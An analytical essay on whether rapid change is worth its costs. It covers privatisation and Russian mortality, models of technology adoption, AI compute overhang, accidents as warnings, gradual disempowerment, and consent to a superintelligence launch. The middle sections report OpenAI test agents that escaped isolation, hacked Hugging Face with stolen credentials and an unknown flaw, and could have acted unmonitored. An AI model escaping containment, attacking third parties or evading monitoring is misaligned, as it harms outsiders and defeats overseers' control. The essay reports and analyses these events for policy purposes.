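The most serious charge against the fast reforms is that they killed people. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* reports that male life expectancy there returned to its mid-1960s level of about 64 years in the late 1980s, then fell to 57.4 in 1994. According to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, the rate of premature death among Russian men rose by 68 percent between 1990 and 1994. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, by Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, estimates that there were around seven million excess deaths across Eastern Europe in the 1990s.

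Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed part of the rise in deaths on the speed of privatisation. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for income, the freeing of prices and trade, and several other differences, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent increase in the death rate (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). It was also associated with a 56 percent increase in male unemployment, which they suggested as one link between privatisation and the deaths. In countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation,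 the increase in deaths was only 3.4 percent and could easily have been due to chance.

Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, repeated the analysis for the former Soviet countries, since Stuckler and his colleagues had not found a positive correlation in central and eastern Europe. They recoded one measure of mass privatisation to match its published description, allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths, and accounted for each country's long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the correlation, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and long-term trends, privatisation seemed to reduce deaths. Stuckler and his colleagues replied in the same issue of *The Lancet*, but another reanalysis of their data, *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, also disputed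 their result.

Evidence from individual firms also weakens the suggested link through unemployment. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle wrote that he and two colleagues had followed nearly every manufacturing firm inherited from the socialist period in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. They found that privatised firms did not cut many more jobs than similar firms that stayed state-owned, and that firms sold to foreign owners usually hired more people.

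The best evidence for the charge that rapid privatisation raised death rates comes from a more recent study within Russia. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of them, at least 90 percent of that firm's shares had left state ownership within two years; in the other ten, less than half had. The researchers matched the towns on eight characteristics, including wages, pollution and earlier death rates, and interviewed nearly 14,000 people about what had happened to their relatives. Between 1992 and 1998, men of working age in the towns that privatised quickly were 13 percent more likely to die than those in the slower towns (confidence interval 1 to 26 percent), after allowing for drinking, smoking, education and other differences.

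This result is more convincing because death rates in the two groups of towns had not differed between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation, and did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. But the study covered only 20 towns and relied on people's memories of events twenty years earlier. About 13 percent of the men in each group had been out of work in the 1990s, so unemployment can't explain much of the difference in death rates. Losing the housing, clinics and childcare that the large firms had provided may have done more harm.

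Even if the whole 13 percent is due to fast privatisation, it is small compared with a 68 percent rise in premature deaths. Alcohol probably explains more of the rise. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking saved many lives after 1985, and some of the men it saved were heavy drinkers who died when it ended. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how the state's controls on alcohol disappeared almost overnight as the Soviet Union collapsed, and cheap drink became available everywhere. Alcohol's role makes it harder to blame privatisation, but it does little to support rapid change, since ending the controls was a sudden deregulation.

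Defenders of shock therapy often cite Poland, where deaths did not rise as they did in Russia, according to the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality*. Poland is good evidence against the claim that every kind of fast reform kills, but weak evidence against what Stuckler and his colleagues argue about privatisation, because Poland privatised slowly. The Czech Republic is a better example because it privatised quickly, through vouchers, and *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’* reports a fairly steady fall in Czech mortality in the 1990s and 2000s. Fast privatisation probably did some harm in Russian company towns, where one firm supplied both the jobs and the clinic, and much less in places where people had other support.

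### Where the comparison with technology fails

A government that regrets cutting a tariff can raise it again, and one that regrets selling a railway can buy it back. Reversal may be expensive and can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime, but the country can still change its policy. Reformers had to work hard to make their changes permanent, but the danger with some technologies, such as a published method for making a deadly virus, is that they can't be withdrawn.

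In Dewatripont and Roland's argument for stages, a country can try part of a reform, see the result and go back. If the full step can't be undone, an informative trial is worth even more, but a small trial may not reveal what the full step would do. Doctors can learn a good deal about how a vaccine will affect a million patients from a trial with a thousand volunteers, but testing a weak AI system may reveal much less about a far stronger one.

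The advice to invent quickly and tax the use of inventions suits machines that replace clerks, but it doesn't address dangers that arise in the laboratory, before there is any use to tax. Holding back adoption also requires control over everyone who might use the invention. Colombia could set its own tariffs whatever its neighbours did, but a country that taxes a dangerous technology is still exposed to an accident in a country that doesn't.

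These economic models include no risk of extinction, and every path in them eventually leads to the same richer economy. They can help a government decide how quickly firms should automate office work, but not how long to delay a system that might kill everyone. Adding even a small risk of extinction to Lehr and Restrepo's model could reverse their finding that slower invention lowers welfare. In their calculation, halving the pace of automation lowered welfare by 0.42 percent. If extinction would destroy all the welfare they measure, halving the pace would be worth that loss as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.42 percentage points.

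## Whether early shocks prevent worse ones later

Dewatripont and Roland valued a partial reform because it would show voters what the remaining reforms might do. Some people who favour speed claim more broadly that a disruption now makes later disruptions smaller. Forest managers have found something similar. Where they put out every small fire, dead wood builds up and makes the eventual large fire harder to stop.

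People defend the claim that early shocks prevent worse ones later with three arguments, which depend on different facts. The argument from learning is that using a technology reveals harms that nobody can find by studying it. The argument from accidents is that a visible disaster frightens people into adopting safeguards. The argument from overhang is that unused capacity, such as computing power, builds up during a pause, so progress is abrupt when it resumes.

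### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that adopted the technology can't go back. As years pass without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe. If λ is the yearly chance that a harmful technology reveals itself, then

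odds of harm after t quiet years = odds today × e^(−λt).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of harm and set λ at 5 percent. After twenty quiet years the chance of harm is about 8 percent, and after forty it is about 3 percent. An industry should adopt the technology once

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (total loss if the industry is stuck with it),

where μ is the current chance that the technology is harmful and η is the chance that the industry can't go back. If η is one half, the three numbers multiply to 0.5 percent at the start, so the year's gain has to exceed one two-hundredth of the possible loss.

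The industries where a disaster would do the least damage adopt the technology first, and in the example all industries have adopted it after about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay gives up little of what it will eventually produce. Faster improvement is a reason to delay only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For smaller harms, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

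The long waits also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Industries would therefore gain almost nothing from it in the early years, and in the 2.6 percent case the formula has every industry waiting about 18 years before starting. A technology that was already much more useful should spread sooner.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that people in this model learn by waiting, however little they use the technology, which he calls "lab learning". In his own model, a harm shows up only in use, and doubling the use doubles the chance of noticing it.

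Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year but has a 20 percent chance of a hidden harm of 50 a year, so on average it breaks even. People choose how much to use it this year, then choose again next year using what they have learned. If the harm exists, using the technology everywhere for a year is certain to reveal it, while using it for half its purposes or spending the year studying it each has an even chance. The table gives the average total over both years.

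| How people learn | Can they stop? | Use it everywhere now | Use it for half now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| By use | No | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| By study | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| By study | No | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and can stop whenever they like, they should use it everywhere at once, because they will find out for certain and keep it only if it is harmless. If they can't stop, they will find out too late to act on it, so a partial trial is better. If they can learn by studying the technology without using it, and its use is irreversible, they should wait.

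The two papers differ, then, on whether people learn about a harm over time or through use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn over time, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In their conclusion, they accept that early use might teach people something, which could justify trying the technology in a few industries.

When people can stop, Gans finds that it can be worth adopting a technology that does more harm than good in its first year on average. If next year matters as much as this one, the highest acceptable chance of harm is

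2b/(b + d),

where b is the yearly benefit and d the yearly damage. In the example this is one third, compared with one fifth if nobody could learn anything. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to one half. But at one half, the payoffs in his model add up to an average loss of 10, so the sign must be a mistake.

The case for speed also depends on how much use it takes to notice a harm. In Gans's model, using a technology for a tenth of its purposes gives only a one in ten chance of discovering the harm. Many harms appear with much less use. If a drug has a side effect in one patient in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Giving the drug to three million people at once would reveal little more and would harm many more people. Gans agrees that testing in advance works well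 for drugs and buildings, but he thinks it works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless until everyone uses it.

Learning by use justifies hurrying only if small trials would miss the harm and people can undo it once they find it. Nobody could learn from a harm that killed everyone, and people recognise some smaller harms only after the technology has become hard to give up.

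### What builds up during a pause

People who worry about an overhang expect a pause in AI development to be followed by a sudden catch-up, much as tenants may face ten years of rent increases at once when a government lifts a ten-year freeze. Grace has heard a version of this objection to slowing AI, that moving faster now might make progress smoother or force it to be slower later.

Suppose the computing power available for training an AI model grows fourfold every year, and a law stops laboratories from training larger models for two years while chip factories keep running. When the law expires, a laboratory can train a model with sixteen times the computing power of its last one. Without the law, it would first have trained one with four times the power, which people could have studied before the larger model arrived.

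The larger model would have arrived at about the same time without the law, or sooner, so the overhang does not bring it forward. The pause makes things worse only if the harm from missing the intermediate model outweighs the benefit of two years of preparation. That could happen if researchers learn mostly by examining each new model, but it is less likely if they can use the two years to improve tests and security for the models they already have.

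An overhang also requires a stock of chips or ideas that keeps growing while its use is restricted. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes regulating the production and trade of computing power, which would limit the stock of chips as well as their use. Investors might also build fewer chip factories if they expected a long pause, although there would still be demand for chips to run existing models. Ideas are harder to restrict than chips, so some overhang would probably remain.

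A government could also end the pause in steps, letting laboratories double their computing power every three months, with tests between doublings. The sixteenfold increase would then take a year instead of a day. This wouldn't help if the pause collapsed because a rival broke it, which is a more serious worry than a pause that ends on schedule.

People who want to speed up AI development now so that progress will be slower later must assume that it uses up a fixed stock of resources, such as chips. If faster development attracts money for more chip factories, speeding up now also makes later progress faster.

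### When accidents lead to safeguards

Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. A bill to tighten American drug law had been making little progress in the Senate. Congress passed it in 1962, after the news of the malformations. The law required companies to show that new drugs worked before selling them.

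Thalidomide is good evidence that an accident can get a stalled safeguard adopted. But Americans learned from harm done to people in other countries. The drug had not gone on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, kept asking for more evidence of its safety.

An accident can prevent a worse one only if people notice it, find its cause, adopt a safeguard that works against the larger danger, and keep that safeguard until the danger arrives. Fear doesn't always lead them to the right safeguard. After the accident at Fukushima, Germany closed reactors that were much safer than the coal plants that replaced them.

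### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two AI models, one of them unreleased, in a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

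OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, and by 29 July it was working with outside research groups METR and Redwood Research on an independent assessment of how the agents had behaved. OpenAI later described the attack as a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

There had been earlier warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or did not act on, including models breaking out of their test environments.

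This is a problem for the idea that small shocks prevent large ones, since earlier small shocks did not prevent this one. The attack that got a response had a victim outside the company and made the news. If that is typical, a useful warning has to be large enough to notice but small enough to survive, and nobody can count on getting one that size.

The incident also blurs Gans's distinction between study and use. OpenAI discovered the danger in a test, while one of the two models was still unreleased. This supports Acemoglu and Lensman's view that people can learn without widespread adoption. But the test reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Studying a system that can escape is safe only if the laboratory can contain it.

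### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and devoted more computing power to monitoring the reasoning its models write out as they work. Even so, in September, two months after the attack, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models.

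The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. That is too short to create much of an overhang. Even if computing power grew fourfold every year, it would grow by only about 4 percent in 11 days.

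During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites depend on. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses in its own systems before it resumed training. This is some evidence that the company learned from the July attack, because in September it stopped work over a much smaller sign of escape than those it had missed or failed to act on in May and June.

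It is harder to tell how much safer the systems are. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What governments did

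By 23 July, two days after the disclosure, members of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

The main agreement with the industry was a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A company that breaks its promise may lose its reputation, but the accord gives no regulator the power to stop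 it.

California's attorney general went further, serving OpenAI with a subpoena in October and suing it on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court order to change its practices or give up profits could matter much more.

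The lawsuit also concerns what others can learn from the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly, published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. It adds that every major laboratory has found the same problem.

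METR wants independent investigators to find the cause of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether agents had deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months. Without one, a company may block the route its agents used but not fix whatever led them to look for it.

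Congress has moved more slowly than the attorney general. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, lists bills that would require shutdown switches, independent audits or incident reports, and one that would bar the release of superintelligence. But on 4 December the Associated Press reported that there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that a new cross-party group in the House plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction.

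### Why one accident can't settle the question

Some of this might have happened without the attack. The FRONTIER Act dates from June 2026, a month before the attack, and would require audits and incident reports and let the government suspend dangerous AI work. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that a bipartisan Senate bill owed more to an Anthropic researcher's resignation than to the attack.

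Other events were also pushing American politics in the same direction. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But some of those voters may have disliked data centres because of electricity bills and never have heard of Hugging Face. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China then gave Congress a separate reason to regulate the industry. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but we can't credit the July attack with any of that without knowing how they would have answered had it not happened.

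New safeguards matter only if they lead to fewer or smaller disasters, and it is too early to know whether they will. The thalidomide law lasted for decades, but people can also lose interest or assume that the last accident solved the problem. Famous examples are misleading because people forget the accidents that didn't lead to reform.

Comparing many accidents, including ones that nobody acted on, would give better evidence. For OpenAI, investigators could compare how often agents escaped per thousand tests before and after July. The reported total of more than 80 incidents isn't enough for this comparison, because it doesn't include when they happened, how serious they were or how many tests the company ran. The total might also rise because the company got better at noticing incidents.

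### Harms too slow to cause alarm

Some dangers may never produce an accident. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future through many small changes, without any AI system rebelling or any sudden catastrophe.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step toward replacing people with AI may look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps its human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may get better advice from machines than from officials.

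These changes can reinforce each other. Firms that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and those laws then make people even less necessary. Eventually people might lose the economic and political power to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of power could become permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

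Suppose taxes on wages provide half of a government's revenue, and that share falls by one percentage point a year. After forty years it is 10 percent, and the government depends much less on its citizens' work. No single year's decline would have caused mass protests, though a fall of forty points in one year probably would have. A slow harm can therefore be more dangerous than a fast one, because people get used to each change and have no clear point at which to resist.

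An accelerationist might conclude that the change should come fast enough for people to notice. But faster change also leaves them less time to respond, and they might notice only after they had lost the power to act. Other accidents won't necessarily help either. The safeguards that followed the Hugging Face attack are meant to keep agents inside their test environments and under human instruction, but an agent that obeyed every instruction could still replace the people an institution used to need.

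The danger comes from change that nobody is watching, so gradual mitigation can address it if it includes measurement. A government could track the share of income that goes to workers, or how many of its own decisions officials still make, and agree in advance to act if a figure falls too far. Slow harms also sometimes provoke resistance. American voters reacted to the loss of factory jobs, though too late to save most of them. I would not rely on resistance when the harm also weakens people's ability to bargain with the institutions responsible or vote them out.

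### Why accidents are not worth wanting

Someone can think that accidents teach valuable lessons and still try to prevent every one of them, just as doctors can learn from post-mortems without wanting patients to die.

A harder case is an accident that would save more people than it killed. If an accident that killed 100 people lowered the chance of one killing a million by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 1,000 lives on average, ten times as many as it killed. Someone who cared only about the total number of deaths might think it worth provoking. But nobody could know those numbers beforehand, and a cyberattack or an escaped virus might do far more damage than intended. People might also learn the wrong lesson, as they did in Germany after Fukushima.

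Provoking a small accident to prevent a larger one is harder to justify than vaccination, which also deliberately does a small harm to prevent a larger one. Doctors control the dose, test the vaccine first and ask the patient's permission. Someone who provoked an accident would have no such control, and would be using the victims to frighten everyone else. If people found out, they would also have a good reason to distrust the next warning, even if it were true.

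There are also safer ways to get the same information. In September, OpenAI found escape routes by having agents search for them while it monitored the agents. Investigators could also learn from past accidents, including the 80 or more that OpenAI reported to California, if the company gave them the details.

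## Who bears the cost and who may decide

The people harmed by a useful accident are seldom the people it protects, whereas the person who feels the pain of pulling off a plaster also gets the healed arm. Bostrom's main models come close to the plaster case, since they describe an average person with 40 years to live. But he also considers how people's interests differ, and finds that a launch date that suits some would be bad for others.

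### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom argues that old and sick people should usually want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people, because they are more likely to die while they wait. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying within a year. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and safety work lowers that risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's timing formula, the best launch date for the 85-year-old is about four months away, when the risk would be 48 percent.

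A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so waiting another year adds almost nothing to their chance of dying. If their death rate rises with age as usual, they should want to wait more than 25 years, until the risk from superintelligence has fallen to 2 or 3 percent.

Poor people have another reason to favour speed, since they have less to lose from a failed launch and their lives could improve more. Someone whose remaining life would grow from 40 years to 60 after a successful launch should accept up to a 33 percent risk of failure if their quality of life stayed the same, and up to 87 percent if it became five times as good.

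Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more remaining years of life on average, and so more time to wait, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the difference in average remaining years is smaller.

Prioritarianism therefore strengthens the case for speed. An extra year may do more good for someone who has few left, but even if it did a sick person and a healthy one equal good, a prioritarian would rather give it to the sick one.

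But this argument assumes that the worst-off would get the treatments. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, and the people who carry out a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he doesn't examine this in his paper. Who gets the treatments matters a great deal if the medical gains are modest. Suppose a launch has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and a treatment would add 30 years to the life of someone with 30 years left. A rich person who is sure to get the treatment can expect 48 years with the launch, instead of 30 without it. A poor person gains from the launch only if their chance of getting the treatment is better than one in four.

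### Whether seventy years is enough

The effect of prioritarianism also depends on which age group counts as worse off. It gives extra weight to old people if having few years left makes someone worse off, and to young people if having lived few years does.

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The second measure favours the 10-year-old, but he finds it more plausible that their claims are equal. He prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, today's 80-year-olds can expect shorter lives in total than young people, who will benefit from decades of medical progress, so this measure also tends to favour speed. He reaches no firm conclusion about poor countries, where many children die.

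On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer than that adds little. This view favours delay because centuries of extra life, the main benefit in his models, would hardly count. It also gives priority to young people, who might not reach seventy if the launch fails. Most 20-year-olds in rich countries will reach seventy anyway, so a successful launch would add only a few years that count, while a 20 percent risk of extinction would take more than nine such years from them on average. An 80-year-old has already had a full life and loses little either way.

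Bostrom thinks the view is mistaken, because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, and superintelligence might restore people's youth. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, even when they are ill. But its questions covered only a single year, so it doesn't show that a person's eight hundredth year would matter as much as their thirtieth. Someone could reasonably hold a weaker version of the view, in which later years count for something but the first seventy count for more. This version would still favour a longer delay than one that treats every year alike.

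### Killing 97 percent of people for certain

The reader who compared a risky launch to killing 97 percent of people to benefit the rest was relying on Bostrom's footnote 21. Bostrom writes there that the risk in his models can also represent the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill.

The objection also applies at lower risks. By the same equivalence, launching at the basic model's threshold of 18.6 percent is as good as a launch that would certainly kill about 1.5 billion people and give everyone else very long lives.

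Unfair odds can't explain the whole problem. Suppose a lottery chose the victims, taking whole groups of family and friends together, and each person faced the same chance of death and the same possible gain as in a risky launch. The lottery would be mass murder, even though someone who cared only about the length of their own life would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

The model correctly adds up how many years people can expect to live, but the objection shows that a policy can raise that total and still be unacceptable.

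The reader also argued that anyone who is horrified by the lottery and cares even slightly about future generations should reject a risky launch, which might leave no survivors. This doesn't follow, because the lottery is horrifying partly in that somebody deliberately kills people. Most of us accept a government building a motorway even though it knows some people will die on it, but nobody would accept it shooting the same number of people to save everyone else the same travelling time.

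Bostrom's similar distinction between killing people and allowing technology to progress defends a government that declines to ban an AI system better than it defends a company that launches one. The company's own action might kill people, as a reckless driver's might, even though it doesn't want anyone to die.

### Who may take a risk for everyone

A heart patient can accept a dangerous operation because the life at risk is their own, but a company that launched superintelligence would be accepting the risk on behalf of everyone else.

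Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives an advanced AI might endanger. The comparison is unfair to Altman in one respect, since AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but large benefits don't remove the need to ask. A surgeon needs permission even for an operation that will probably save the patient.

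The Manhattan Project took such a risk without asking the public. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three of them studied the question, though their report still called for further work. The test went ahead, and the public knew nothing about it.

The medical rule is hard to apply to a whole population. If everyone had a veto, a single person could stop any project that affected the world, however beneficial. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström instead wants democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for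 the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

That would be much better than leaving the decision to a few executives who might gain money and glory from a launch. But a majority can also impose a risk on people who reject it. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and can't vote, although according to Bostrom's analysis, children have some of the strongest reasons to wait. Their parents would presumably consider their interests, but nobody can be sure how much.

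People would also need to agree to the total risk, because accepting the risk of one launch does not mean accepting the combined risk of many. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If ten companies each launched a system with a separate 2 percent risk, the total would be about 18 percent. After 35 such launches, extinction would be more likely than not.

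### People did not choose delay either

Accelerationists can reply that delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A woman with a terminal illness might die during a pause she voted against, when AI could have found a cure in time. Neither launching nor waiting will have everyone's consent, so lack of consent alone can't settle the question.

Launching a technology exposes people to a new danger, while delaying it leaves them with dangers they already faced. A dying woman may be entitled to try an untested drug, but she isn't entitled to have it put in the town's water supply, even if she could get it no other way. People who want to launch therefore bear a heavier burden of proof.

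They could meet that burden if the danger to others were small enough and the benefit certain enough. A government that banned a safe and proven cure would share responsibility for the deaths that followed, even though the disease existed before the ban. But nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or that it would produce the cures Bostrom hopes for, so the complaint against delay is weaker at present.

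People can also review a delay every year and end it, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to prefer delay when the risk is uncertain, although it doesn't help anyone who dies before the next review.

### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Consent is too strict a test for most economic changes. A baker doesn't need a rival's permission to open a better shop across the road. It seems more reasonable to ask the people who gain from a disruption to compensate those who lose.

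In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for economic changes: a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose new machines earn a firm an extra £10 million but cost its workers £6 million in pay. The firm could give the workers £6 million and keep £4 million, so the machines pass the test. But they pass even if the firm gives the workers nothing and leaves them £6 million poorer.

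If the firm does pay, the workers have much less to complain about, because the payment can make up for most of their financial loss. They may still miss their trade or their position in the town.

A broken promise of compensation can be worse than no promise, because it may persuade workers to stop resisting before the machines are running, while the firm still needs them and they can still threaten to strike. American workers displaced by trade, for example, were promised help, but the programme replaced almost none of the earnings they lost to Chinese competition. People who remember a broken promise will also have good reason to oppose the next change, even if it would help them.

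It would therefore be safer to arrange the payment before the disruption. A firm could give workers shares in its profits before it installed the machines, or a law could start payments automatically when employment in a trade fell by a set amount.

Nobody can compensate the dead, but a company could pay people in advance to accept a risk of death, as employers do when they pay more for dangerous work. Jones values a year of life in the United States at $250,000. At that value, someone with 40 years left would be owed about $100,000 for accepting a 1 percent risk of death. Paying that to every American would cost about $34 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Some people would refuse at any price, and people in other countries would have to be paid too.

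Delay raises the same difficulty, because no payment can help a patient who dies before a cure arrives. A government could spend more on other medical research during a pause, which would help some of the people waiting.

### How fast Americans want AI to develop

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) report whether American adults think AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a similar question from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports registered voters' views on the pace of AI use.

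| Poll | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | Registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The results are so similar that they leave little doubt most Americans think AI is moving too fast. But these questions don't show how much slower people want it to go, or what they would give up to slow it down.

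Some polls ask people to weigh speed against getting AI right, but their wording may influence the answers. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77 percent of people in an Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23 percent preferred rapid progress with a risk of mistakes. Mentioning mistakes may have made people less likely to choose the faster option.

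Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, which found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is compatible with slowing down only if China slows down too.

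Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to the choice Bostrom discusses. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would be far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. 58 percent said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, and 66 percent said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

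Sixty-four percent of respondents thought that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Only 16 percent wanted development to continue through normal business or as fast as possible. The exact figures warrant some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published the survey, and because respondents read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks.

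Older people do not seem to want the speed that would benefit them according to Bostrom's analysis. In Bryson Gillette's survey, opponents of building superhuman AI under current conditions tended to be older than supporters. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 91 percent of baby boomers wanted slower AI, compared with 63 percent of millennials and 74 percent of Generation Z. However, the December Fox News poll and the Associated Press poll found more concern among people under 30 than among older people.

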